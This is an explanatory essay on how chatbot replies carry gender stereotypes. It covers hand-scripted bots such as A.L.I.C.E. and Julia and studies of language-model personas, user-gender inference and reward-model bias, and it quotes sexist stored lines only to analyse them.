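# Gender stereotypes in chatbot replies and how they affect users' perceptions

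## What does it mean for a chatbot's reply to carry a gender stereotype?

A conversational agent is software that converses with people in ordinary language. Agents that use text are usually called chatbots, and those that speak, such as Alexa or Siri, are usually called voice assistants. Many agents have a persona, a character conveyed through a name, a self-description, a tone and a few stated tastes. Users often take this character to be a woman or a man. Gender stereotypes are shared beliefs about the traits, roles, looks or occupations of women or men as groups. An agent's replies can express such beliefs, and users can apply the same beliefs when they judge the agent.

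Suppose a woman named Sarah asks her broadband company's chatbot, Emma, why her connection drops every evening. The reply gives the correct steps for restarting the router, then adds, "I'm hopeless with gadgets, so I leave this sort of thing to my husband. Maybe yours could take a look?" This remark carries a stereotype in three places, which are worth separating because researchers need different methods to find them and they may do different kinds of harm.

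### Where the stereotype sits

Stereotypes are most obvious in what the agent says about itself. Emma is a program, so it has no husband and has never struggled with a gadget. The sentence serves only to fill in Emma's persona, and it uses the stereotype of a woman who cannot cope with machines.

The reply also makes a claim about other people, that husbands are the ones who fix routers. A chatbot can make such a claim without having a persona or saying anything about itself, for example by writing a story in which the surgeon is a man and the nurse is a woman. The main concern here is whether users come to believe the stereotype. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype*, report that human-like chatbots had this effect on conservative women, so the finding doesn't cover users in general.

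Finally, the agent's advice or tone can change with the user's apparent gender. "Maybe yours could take a look?" assumes that Sarah is a woman with a husband who understands routers better than she does. If a user named Daniel had sent the same question, the reply might have gone straight to the settings menu. Sarah can spot the assumption because it is explicit in the reply. She couldn't have known if her answer had only been shorter and more soothing than Daniel's. Researchers usually look for such differences with paired prompts, two messages that are identical except for a sign of the sender's gender.

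An agent can avoid gender stereotypes in one of these places and still show them in another. Removing the husband from Emma's persona would fix the stereotype there, but it wouldn't change how the system handles the names Sarah and Daniel.

### Scripted and generated replies

How hard the remark is to find or remove depends on how it got there. In older agents, a person wrote each reply in advance, and the software sent it when a user's message matched a pattern. If a reply includes the words "my husband", every customer whose message matches the pattern will see them unless someone deletes them from the script. A critic can, at least in principle, read all the replies.

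A generated reply has no such author, because a language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing, composes it word by word during the conversation. The same question may produce the remark about the husband one day and not the next. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) point out that gendered patterns therefore emerge in conversations that cannot necessarily be reproduced, which makes it harder to show that a model repeats stereotypes. Researchers have to collect many replies and count how often the stereotypes appear, instead of reading a file. Many agents mix the two methods, because a company can write the name and character by hand and have a model generate the sentences.

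### What a gender stereotype contains

"Hopeless with gadgets" carries a gender stereotype because it matches a belief that many people hold about women. Psychologists commonly divide such beliefs into four components: traits, role behaviours, physical appearance and occupation. Emma's remark contains a trait (incompetence with technology) and a role behaviour (leaving repairs to a husband). A chatbot that described its blonde hair would add appearance, and one that mentioned its earlier job as a receptionist would add occupation. *The stereotypes of man and woman in Poland* credits the American psychologists Deaux and Lewis with showing in the 1980s that these beliefs form a coherent structure with several levels. A user who picks up one component from a chatbot's reply may well assume the others.

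The beliefs come at least partly from what people see women and men doing. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the role of a mother requires caring behaviour, so observers infer that mothers are kind and warm, and then associate those traits with women generally. *The Times They Are a-Changing … or Are They Not?* found that people still perceived strong differences between women and men in 2014, even though the stereotypes might have been expected to weaken as more women took paid work. The study compared ratings from the early 1980s with new ones from 2014, in which participants judged how likely a typical man or woman was to have various characteristics from the four components.

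Much of this content falls along two dimensions, warmth and competence, on which people judge all kinds of social groups. In *Bits and Biases*, Macieira, Pinto and colleagues (2025) describe warmth as the impression that someone has good intentions, which people infer from honesty, friendliness and sincerity. Competence is the impression that someone can act on those intentions, which people infer from knowledge, creativity and efficiency. Chatbot studies usually measure both dimensions with a few rating questions; Macieira and colleagues used six, each with a nine-point scale. The way people talk about AI gives some support for applying these dimensions to chatbots. *Human 2.0?* describes a 12-month study of 12,000 metaphors that people offered for AI, in which descriptions moved away from search engines and computers and towards human traits such as warmth and competence in the year after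 ChatGPT's release.

Classic American research from the 1970s found that people stereotyped women as warm and expressive, and men as competent and rational. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) found a more complicated picture when 628 American adults described men, women or themselves. The study used similar concepts, communality (attention to others) and agency (taking charge), and divided them into seven narrower dimensions. Raters of both sexes still described women as more communal than men, but they disagreed about agency. Men generally described women as less agentic than men, while women described women as less assertive than men but equally independent and equally able to lead. Both groups rated women and men equally high on instrumental competence, roughly the ability to get a task done.

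A researcher studying whether users stereotype a female chatbot has to decide which part of the stereotype to ask about. In *Impact of Chatbot Gender on User's Stereotypical Perception and Satisfaction*, Baxter, McDonnell and McLoughlin (2018) had 60 people rate chatbots on seven-point scales, using words such as "assertive", "determined" and "authoritative" for agency and "affable", "friendly" and "polite" for communion. The words came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1970s. None of these three agency words describes how well the chatbot knows its subject, so a user could easily find Emma unassertive but well informed about routers.

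### Why people might stereotype a machine

These beliefs are all about human beings, but people may also apply them to a broadband company's help chatbot. The main reason to expect this is a theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues developed in the early 1990s. It holds that people apply to computers the social rules they have learned for dealing with one another. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, an abstract for a talk, Nass (1992) gave the example of the rule that "praise of others is more valid than praise of self", and said that even people who knew computers well used such rules when judging them.

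The best-known experiment in this line of research tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and then praised its own performance as a tutor. Half of the participants evaluated the tutor on the same computer, and half used an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks, and participants did the same with the computer. Their average evaluation was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Participants in such experiments denied that computers deserved any social treatment.

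The proposed explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that spoke or gave praise was alive, so people developed automatic reactions to such signals, which occur before they consider that the speaker is a machine. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) calls these responses "mindless" and counts gender stereotyping among them. If this explanation applies to chatbots, a gender cue, which is any feature (a name, a voice, a picture, a choice of words, a topic) from which users infer a gender, should bring to mind the category "woman" or "man" and its stereotype, which then influences how users judge the replies. A voice alone seemed to be enough in a 1997 experiment, where users credited a female-voiced computer with more knowledge of love and relationships and a male-voiced one with more knowledge of technical subjects.

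There are good reasons not to treat this prediction as settled, and one is that text may be a weaker social cue than voice. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, revised the theory by ranking the cues. Faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and human-like or animal-like shapes are primary cues, and each should be enough to set off a social response. Language is a secondary cue, neither sufficient nor necessary, because its effect depends so much on the wording. Warm, informal language works better than cold, formal language. On this account, users should respond less socially to a text chatbot than to a voice assistant, and their response should depend heavily on the chatbot's wording.

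A more serious problem is that the politeness result did not replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, compared with ten per group in the original, and found the same average, 5.7, on both machines. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data over a network, which would have given them reason to be polite to both. The original effect, measured in 20 students, may also have been smaller than it looked. The replication did not test gender stereotyping either. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the finding for desktop computers but argues that the theory should still hold for language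 models, because they are an emerging technology and give richer social cues. That is reasonable, but if Heyselaar is right, people will stop responding socially to language models as they get used to them.

Recent experiments on stereotypes themselves also give mixed support. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 people computer-generated faces that were masculine, feminine or neutral. The face's gender alone did not significantly affect how agentic or communal participants judged it to be. A face is a primary cue in Lombard and Xu's ranking, so it seems that a cue can be strong enough to make people respond socially without making them stereotype. Macieira and colleagues found something similar with age. They showed people a recorded chat with a shopping chatbot called Dave and varied only his portrait. Drawings of a young and an old Dave produced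 no difference in ratings of warmth or competence. With realistic photographs, participants rated the young Dave as warmer, which is the reverse of the usual stereotype about older people, although they guessed the older man's age at only about 45.

These experiments varied a picture but gave the agent nothing stereotyped to say. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) observes that the older CASA studies typically consisted of a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot's unprompted remark about its husband is a far more obvious cue than a face. CASA gives a reason to expect users to react to such a remark as they would if a woman had made it, but experiments on replies have to establish whether they do.

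### Credible, believable, rational

Those experiments need to measure the user's reaction, and the terms for it are easy to confuse. Credibility is a user's judgment that an agent is competent, trustworthy and well-meaning, a division that goes back to Aristotle. *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine …* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) applies the same three parts to AI assistants, calling them competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. *Source Credibility Measures* (McCroskey and Teven, 1999) provides a standard questionnaire with 18 pairs of opposite words, six for each part, and a seven-point scale between the words in each pair. "Stupid" against "bright" counts towards competence, "phony" against "genuine" towards trustworthiness, and "insensitive" against "sensitive" towards goodwill. Each part is scored separately from 6 to 42. It is better to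 keep these scores separate, because a user might find Emma's confession both friendly and incompetent, and the gain in goodwill and the loss in competence would cancel out in a total.

Believability is the degree to which an agent seems like a living character, whether or not anyone can rely on what it says. Designers took the idea from animation, where an audience can be absorbed in a character whose advice nobody would take. The husband probably makes Emma more believable, but he is made up, and a user who thinks about that may trust the chatbot less. Researchers mostly measure believability by asking people for ratings, sometimes repeatedly. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less believable with each conversation. In contests modelled on Turing's imitation game, judges have instead scored how human a hidden conversation partner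 seemed.

Perceived rationality is a user's judgment that an agent's replies make sense, fit the question and agree with one another. Emma's remark about a marriage is likely to lower it, because Sarah had asked about a router. It would fall further if the chatbot described itself as single ten minutes later. Perceived rationality has no standard scale, so researchers approximate it with ratings of competence, intelligence or coherence. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, for instance, uses perceived intelligence to help explain why some students trust a machine more than others do. These substitutes are rough, because a user may think an agent highly intelligent and still notice that it has contradicted itself. The politeness experiment asked whether the tutor was "analytical", but the analysis combined that answer with ratings such as "fun" and "warm"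 into a single score for how positively people felt, so the score doesn't show how they judged the tutor's reasoning.

The substitutes have another problem, specific to gender. Competence and rationality are part of the traditional stereotype of men, so users who rate a female chatbot low on competence may have noticed something wrong with its replies or may just be applying the stereotype. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep the replies fixed and change the chatbot's gender, or keep the gender fixed and change how coherent the replies are.

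## How did hand-written replies come to contain gender stereotypes?

A person wrote every gendered remark in an older chatbot. The best-known early program was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule attached to that word, so a user who mentioned their mother might read, "Tell me more about your family." Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E., which dates from 1995, worked in much the same way. Wallace writes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* that it had roughly 41,000 rules, compared with about 200 for ELIZA. More than 500 volunteers contributed to A.L.I.C.E.

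### How the program picks a reply

A rule in A.L.I.C.E. has two main parts. The pattern describes the messages that the rule covers, and the template holds the reply. An asterisk or an underscore in a pattern stands for one or more words of any kind. If Emma, the broadband company's chatbot, ran on rules like these, its file might include the following:

| Pattern | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| MY CONNECTION DROPS * | Please unplug your router, wait thirty seconds and plug it in again. |
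| MY HUSBAND DIED * | I'm sorry for your loss. Our bereavement team can close the account for you. |
| HUSBAND | My husband does all the repairs in our house. I'd be lost without him! |
| _ HUSBAND * | (the same reply as for HUSBAND) |
| * | Sorry, I was miles away! Could you put that another way? |

Suppose a customer types, "My connection drops every evening." The program ignores capitalization and goes through the message word by word. At each word it tries an underscore first, then the exact word, then an asterisk. The only pattern that begins with an underscore also needs the word "husband", so the program goes back and tries the exact words. "My", "connection" and "drops" fit the first pattern, the asterisk matches "every evening", and the customer gets the router instructions. If a customer asks "Is there an outage in Leeds?", the message matches none of the first four patterns. The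 program then falls back on the lone asterisk, which matches anything, and replies that Emma was miles away.

Suppose a widow writes, "My husband died and I need to close his account." The file contains a reply offering condolences, but the program never reaches it because it tries the underscore before any exact word. The underscore matches "my", the next word is "husband", and the asterisk matches the rest, so the program replies that Emma would be lost without her own husband. Whoever wrote that line was probably thinking of customers who ask whether Emma is married, but the rule checks only for the word "husband". If the rule had used an asterisk instead of the underscore, the program would have tried the exact words first and sent the condolences.

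A.L.I.C.E. can take some account of context, because a writer can make a rule depend on the program's previous reply. For instance, "yes" can get one answer after a question about films and another after a question about cars. Wallace thought that casual conversation rarely needs more than this, because most replies depend only on the message just before them. That may be true of small talk, but it does little to keep a persona consistent. For example, in a rule file from the ALICE A.I. Foundation (2011), a user who asks about A.L.I.C.E.'s goal gets a reply chosen at random from a list. One reply is a plan to become smarter than humans and immortal, and another is that A.L.I.C.E. might like to go into law or politics when it gets older.

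The fallback replies could bring in gender without any keyword. The program chose one at random when nothing else matched. Most of the replies Wallace lists are harmless questions about films or foreign languages, but the list also includes "What are you wearing?", "Are you a man or a woman?" and "I like the way you talk." A user who thought A.L.I.C.E. was a woman and had asked about something else could easily have read these as flirting.

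Wallace's method for adding rules probably made gender-stereotyped replies more common. He recommended reading the logs of past conversations, finding the messages that had no specific reply, and writing replies for the most frequent ones first. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but it also brings users' assumptions into the script. If many people use pickup lines on a program with a woman's name, its writers have a reason to store an answer. The 2011 file has a rule for messages that begin "What is a girl like you doing". In the reply, A.L.I.C.E. complains about hackneyed pickup lines, points out that it is made of circuits and rules, and ends with its own gendered assumption about the user, "you must be male!"

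### Passing for human

Part of the reason a program would have a gender at all goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a computer took the man's place. Wallace designed A.L.I.C.E.'s personality for this second version, and describes the program as "a machine, pretending to be a man, pretending to be a woman."

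Later in the same paper, Turing described a version in which gender plays no part and the interrogator only has to tell a person from a machine. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest sponsored by the businessman Hugh Loebner from 1991, was modeled on this version. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) reported that the third contest offered $100,000 to the designer of a program that could fool a panel of judges into thinking it was human. In 2001, ten judges each spent about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, eight connected to programs and two to people, and ranked them from least to most human. A.L.I.C.E. was named the "most human" program that year, as it had been in 2000, and Game Developer lists another win in 2004.

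The contest didn't require a female or stereotyped character, but judges could ask about a program's age, body or home, so the program needed answers a person might give. An honest answer could ruin its chances. Julia, an entrant that Michael Mauldin wrote at Carnegie Mellon University, told one judge that it was 1 year and 10 months old. For the next contest, Mauldin added a "contest mode". Foner (1993), in *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, reprints a test log in which Julia's age changes from 2 years and 6 months to 21 years and 6 months when the mode is switched on.

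Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the prize competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The results of the first contest give this some support, since the highest-ranked program used ELIZA's simple method, which was then 25 years old. Writers who wanted to do well therefore had good reason to work on their chatbot's character.

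Designers turned to film and animation for help with character. Sheryl Brahnam observes in PsychNology Journal (2009) that most developers of human-like interfaces measured success by believability. Disney's animators taught that exaggeration makes a character seem alive, and some agent designers adopted this idea. Brenda Laurel, who has written about computers as theatre, called stereotypes the "marvelous cognitive shorthand" that makes plays and films work.

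A chatbot's writer has only a sentence or two at a time to establish a character, so familiar types such as the cheerful receptionist or the flirt are attractive. Users already know these types and will fill in the rest of the character themselves, but they will fill it in from the stereotype.

### Julia's body, moods and job

Julia is a good example of how far this could go. From January 1990 it ran in TinyMUDs, text-only online worlds where players walked from room to room and talked. It connected to the game as a human player would, and helped players by giving directions, delivering messages and keeping track of where people had been.

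When Foner asked Julia for a description, it replied that it was 5'1" tall, weighed 123 pounds and had frizzy blond hair and dark brown eyes. In an earlier log, it told a different player that it was 5'9" with platinum blond hair and green eyes, so Mauldin may have rewritten the description in between. Julia also told that player that it wanted to have a child someday and that it worked as a secretary at a university. These stored lines cover appearance, role behaviour and occupation, three of the four components of gender stereotypes that psychologists distinguish.

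The moods come closest to the fourth component, traits. Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student who knew that Julia was a program, asked how it was feeling. It replied, "Terrible," and when she asked why, it said, "I have PMS today." Two hours later she asked whether it was human, and it answered, "Not when I'm having my period, Robyn." Foner noticed such remarks on about two days a month, which suggests that Mauldin had programmed them to follow a cycle. The remarks rely on the old joke that women are irritable and irrational at certain times of the month. They also made Julia more convincing as a human, because few people would expect a program to say it was menstruating.

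The same line could appear where it made no sense. In July 1992, a player whom Foner's paper calls Barry spent 13 days trying to seduce Julia and wondered several times how it could type so quickly. When he asked, "How do you do it", the program replied that it had PMS. Foner prints some of the matching code from Colin, a simpler relative of Julia that shared most of its program. In that code, one group of patterns for greetings such as "how are you" accepts any message that contains "how", "do" and "you" in that order. Julia's program probably treated Barry's question about typing speed as a question about its health. Barry didn't notice anything odd and promised not to bother Julia while it had "this chemical imbalance".

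Only part of Julia's script was a caricature of a woman. Julia's topic for one Loebner contest was ice hockey, and the program often fell back on hockey when it had no better reply. A large part of its code detected and deflected sexual advances, which Mauldin needed because most of the players were young men. Foner also thought that the attempt to seem human made Julia much more useful, even to people who knew it was a program. He and others talked to it as they would to another player, and a newcomer who knew how to do that could get help without learning any commands. But a program can understand a plainly worded request without claiming to have periods, so this is a better argument for conversational programs than for the female character Mauldin wrote.

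### Personas in commercial agents

Companies also gave their agents female characters, though they had no judges to fool. The New York Times described Julie, the telephone agent of the American passenger railway Amtrak, as "kinder and gentler" and "unshakably courteous". Sean Zdenek, a scholar of rhetoric, saw in Julie the belief that women are selfless, polite and devoted to pleasing others. Julie is harder to judge than Julia, because a railway would want any agent to be courteous, whatever its gender, and an apology for a late train is not in itself a stereotype. Zdenek's criticism applies to the combination of a courteous manner, a woman's name and a service job.

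The sexual innuendo in Ms. Dewey's replies was evidently deliberate, since Microsoft designed the character to attract attention. Ms. Dewey was a virtual librarian that the company used to publicise its search engine from October 2006 to January 2009. Users typed a search term and watched a woman respond to it, sometimes with a whip or a banana as a prop. In one reply, she told users that if they could get into their computer, "you can do anything you want to me". In another, she said "Safety first" while holding up a motorcycle helmet and a pack of condoms. Miriam Sweeney, who analysed the character, argued that it encouraged users to see "a site of sexual desire" instead of a source of information. The character rebuked users for sexual remarks in some replies and often seemed to be in charge, but Sweeney considered even this authority largely sexual.

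Siri, Alexa and Cortana showed much milder stereotypes. Their gender came mainly from their names, their voices and a few lines about themselves. Costa and Ribas (2018) recorded in *Conversations with ELIZA* that all three had female voices by default, and only Siri offered a male one, in a limited set of languages. Microsoft took the name Cortana from a female character in the video game *Halo*. Siri had a stored reply saying that it "lives to serve". Users could go weeks without hearing such a line, but they heard the voice in every answer.

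### How common were female personas?

These well-known cases may be unusual. Feine and colleagues surveyed a broader set of 1,375 chatbots from the directory chatbots.org. Two online services classified each chatbot's name by gender, a face-recognition service classified its picture, and a text search counted gendered pronouns, such as "she" and "her", in its description. Most of the chatbots had female names, female-looking pictures and descriptions that referred to them as female. The pattern was clearest in customer service, sales and conversations on behalf of a brand. Jung and Bozzon (2023), in *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?*, give the overall figure as around 77 per cent female.

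Software can't detect a gender in a name such as "HelpBot", and Jung and Bozzon don't specify whether the 77 per cent is a share of all 1,375 chatbots or only of those with a recognisable gender. A directory also counts an abandoned experiment and a bank's busy help desk as one chatbot each, so the figure doesn't measure how often people talked to a female agent. The software never analysed the replies, so a chatbot called Emma that only talks about routers would count as female even if its script contained no stereotypes.

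### Developers' reasons and their critics

According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, developers have usually defended female personas by saying that people prefer female voices to male ones, especially when the voice is there to support them. Jung and Bozzon add that people in several studies rated female chatbots as warmer and more human than male ones. Other designers have argued that a computer with a human manner may be less intimidating, and that people already know how to talk to a receptionist. Some developers have admitted that they chose a female agent precisely because it would bring the appropriate stereotypes to mind.

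Siri, Alexa and Cortana place calls, keep diaries and send reminders. Costa and Ribas point out that telephone operators and secretaries used to do these jobs, that most of them were women, and that people came to think of women as naturally suited to serving others. On this view, that history makes a female voice seem right for an assistant, and every assistant that obeys politely helps sustain the expectation. UNESCO's 2019 report on voice assistants made a similar criticism. According to Gendered Innovations, Rachel Adams and Nóra Ní Loideáin go further and argue that such assistants indirectly discriminate against women, in breach of the United Nations convention on discrimination against women.

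Both sides could be right about the facts. Users may prefer a female assistant, and the stereotype may be why. In that case the preference is real but does little to justify the design, much as a restaurant couldn't justify hiring only waitresses by showing that its customers liked them. It then matters a good deal whether female assistants change what people expect of women. Costa and Ribas warn that they might, but they base this on their interpretation of the assistants' voices, tasks and replies, and did not measure users' beliefs. The developers' case also has a gap. Users who prefer a female voice don't necessarily want one that "lives to serve", and none of the reasons above requires it.

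Jung and Bozzon think the debate focuses too much on the choice between male and female. A chatbot presented as a grandmother and one presented as a teenage girl are both female, but people expect more warmth from the grandmother and more competence from the girl. Jung and Bozzon compare Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, a "sympathetic ear" with millions of monthly users, with Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tay learned from its conversations and users had taught it to produce racist and sexist abuse. Still, their general point seems right. A company that wants a warm agent can choose from many characters, most of which don't portray women as needing a man's help with technology.

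### What has changed

Companies have changed their assistants' voices more visibly than their scripted replies. In spring 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and asked them to choose a voice when they set up a device. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa in the same year, but users had to select it. Microsoft has since discontinued Cortana. Companies also rewrote some scripted replies, mainly the flirtatious answers to sexual insults that UNESCO and others had criticised.

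Some newer chatbots have no gendered persona. Jung and Bozzon noted in 2023 that ChatGPT, when asked about its gender, replied that it was a language model without biological characteristics. It also had an abstract logo, where an older agent might have had a woman's face, and its name was not a typical human name.

It is hard to tell how many gendered lines remain in companies' scripts in 2026, because companies generally don't publish them. Outsiders have to keep asking an assistant questions and hope that one triggers such a line. The scripts of A.L.I.C.E. are an exception, because the foundation released them as free software. A file of rules by Wallace (2001) is still online at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and programs. The 2011 file, with its reply to "a girl like you", is also online, and any chatbot built from it will include that reply unless the developer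 removes it.

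## How do language models produce stereotyped replies that nobody wrote?

If a language model wrote Emma's replies, they could include the remark about her husband even though nobody at the broadband company wrote it. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. It picks up stereotypes mainly from the text it learned from. The method of choosing tokens, the persona, the model's inferences about the user and later training can then strengthen or weaken these stereotypes.

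### From training text to a word

During training, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After billions of sentences, the probabilities roughly reflect how often each word comes next in similar passages. Hafner, in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, points out that the training text includes feminist blogs and corporate diversity statements, but also men's-rights forums and celebrity gossip. A model can therefore learn that a sentence beginning "women are" is likely to continue with a sexist stereotype. Hafner stresses that this is not a bug, because the model learns everything else about language the same way.

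Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the nurse said" is followed by "she" 80 per cent of the time in the training text and by "he" the other 20 per cent. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly gives "she" a probability of 0.8. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, about 80 stories in 100 will have a female nurse, matching the training text. If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will, so the imbalance grows even though the model's probabilities are the same.

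Many systems use something in between. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Lower temperatures bring the system closer to always choosing the likeliest word. The chosen word also affects the rest of the reply, because the model predicts each new word from all the words before it. Once the model has called the nurse "she", words that often appear in writing about women become more likely.

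The training text reflects what people write about nurses, which may differ from who does the job, so the fact that most nurses are women may not justify the 80 per cent. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models on ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. The models' choices followed people's beliefs about occupations more closely than they followed American employment statistics, and the models exaggerated stereotypes about women more than those about men.

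### What early neural chatbots learned

Researchers found the same problem in chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) counted gendered words such as "king" and "she" in six collections of conversations used to train chatbots. Male words made up between 50 and 73 per cent of the gendered words in each collection. The share was highest in LIGHT, a set of conversations that paid online workers had written for a fantasy adventure game.

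The workers had also played characters with short written personas, which contained stereotypes of their own. LIGHT had 258 clearly male characters and 159 clearly female ones, and the personas mentioned men nearly three times as often as women. One persona was a mother of eight who always kept "a pleasing disposition and a happy smile". Three reviewers checked the personas for offensive content and none flagged her, which is understandable because a cheerful mother isn't offensive. The problem was how many of the women were wives and mothers who cooked and cleaned.

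Dinan and colleagues then trained a model on Reddit comments and LIGHT, and compared its replies with people's replies. When the human reply contained only female gendered words, nearly 78 per cent of the model's gendered words were male. After a character introduced herself as Abigail, the model replied, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Dinan and colleagues concluded that the model amplified the bias in its data. The 78 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it comes only from conversations in which a person had used female words. A model that copied LIGHT's overall mix regardless of the conversation would have scored about 73 per cent. Most of the error could therefore come from the model not accounting for Abigail being a woman, with amplification adding a few points. The model also searched for the most likely replies instead of picking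 words at random, a method that favours common words, much as in the nurse example.

### An assigned persona

Most companies that use a language model for customer service give it a persona in a hidden instruction, such as "You are Emma, a cheerful receptionist in her twenties." The model then predicts what such a character would say, based on the novels, scripts and forum posts it learned from. Some of the cheerful young receptionists in those texts are probably bad with technology. The instruction therefore makes other parts of the stereotype more likely too, even though the company may have wanted only a friendly tone.

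In an early test of personas, Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave two chatbots, Blender and DialoGPT, one-line personas such as "I am a woman" (*Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*). They tested for offensive replies, agreement with insults about social groups, and negative reactions to statements that members of a group can do a certain job. They also asked 259 questions such as "What is the chef's name?" and counted any reply containing a gendered pronoun as a failure.

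| Persona | Blender: replies without a gendered pronoun | DialoGPT: replies without a gendered pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 60.2% |
| "I am a woman" | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| "I am a man" | 91.1% | 90.3% |

Personas generally improved the results on the other tests too, though by less and not in every case. But part of the improvement in the table came from replies that changed the subject. Without a persona, Blender answered the chef question with "I don't know his name" and failed. With a persona, it replied that it didn't know the chef but did know that "I'm not a good cook", and passed.

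The tests also left out the kind of remark that Emma makes. Sheng and colleagues measured harm in general and harm towards other groups, but not harm towards the persona's own group. A chatbot with the persona "I am a woman" could have said that women like her can't fix routers and still passed the pronoun test, as long as it didn't call the repairman "he". The study therefore doesn't show that female personas are free of stereotypes.

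A later evaluation of personas in ChatGPT had a similar gap. *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (2023) criticised it for measuring only toxicity, which is roughly how abusive or hateful the language is. Emma's remark is polite, so a toxicity test would probably miss it. Personas have also become much easier to create. Sheng and colleagues had to train DialoGPT further before it could take on a persona, whereas a company can now create one with a sentence or two of instructions.

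### What the model infers about the user

A model can also stereotype the person it is talking to. The most direct clue is the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, describes several ways ChatGPT can get it. A user may paste in a CV or write a profile in the settings. ChatGPT's Memory feature can also save facts for later conversations, and the fact it saved most often was the user's name. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats.

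How the name is stored seems to affect the replies. Across 66 kinds of task, differences in replies that reflected harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from Memory as when it came from the user's profile. The same tasks had the worst results in both cases. These differences were rare overall, but a user who once mentioned her name while asking for help with a letter may not expect it to affect the reply to a question about careers months later.

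A model can infer a user's gender from the topics they bring up, even without a name. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this on three freely available models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times. Some conversations included questions about things people associate with women or with men, such as beer with men, while others covered neutral things such as bread and watching films.

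The researchers used probes to find out which gender the models had inferred for the user. A probe is a simple program that learns to read one piece of information from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The probes showed that stereotyped topics could shift the models' inference towards the gender associated with them, even when the user had already stated their gender. In up to 38.6 per cent of such conversations with Llama, the probe read the wrong gender.

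Users can't find out what gender a model has assumed simply by asking it. When users who hadn't stated a gender asked "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped one at most 2 per cent of the time. Indirect questions, where the user asked for advice or a story that depended on who they were, revealed more. When the topics clashed with the gender the user had stated, Gemma's answers to these questions mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

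This is good evidence that models pick up gender from topics, but weaker evidence that it changes ordinary replies. A probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model might not use it. The effect was much smaller in Llama's answers than in its probes. The conversations were also unusually one-sided, with six stereotyped topics in a row, whereas a real user would probably mix topics.

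*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models made little use of the user's voice when choosing between answers that differed only in whether their content was meant for women or for men. The models chose the answer that matched the speaker's gender much more often for women than for men, but the underlying text models already leaned towards the women's version when they had no information about the user. A woman who gets an answer aimed at women from a voice assistant may therefore have received the default rather than a response to her voice, and a man may receive the same answer.

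### Tuning on human ratings

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor chatbot, so developers train it further. They usually start with examples of good conversations. People then compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

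This process can teach a model a stereotype if people tend to choose stereotyped replies, or if the reward model wrongly learns that they do. Even raters who aren't sexist may find a story slightly more natural when the nurse is a woman, and training can turn many slight preferences like this into a consistent pattern in the model's replies.

Reward models seem to favour gender stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models a short text with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. Of 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none favoured the opposite. ArmoRM-8B, the most stereotyped of the five they examined closely, scored the stereotyped continuation higher in about two thirds of the gender pairs. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, so developers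 seem to have dealt with some kinds of stereotype better than others.

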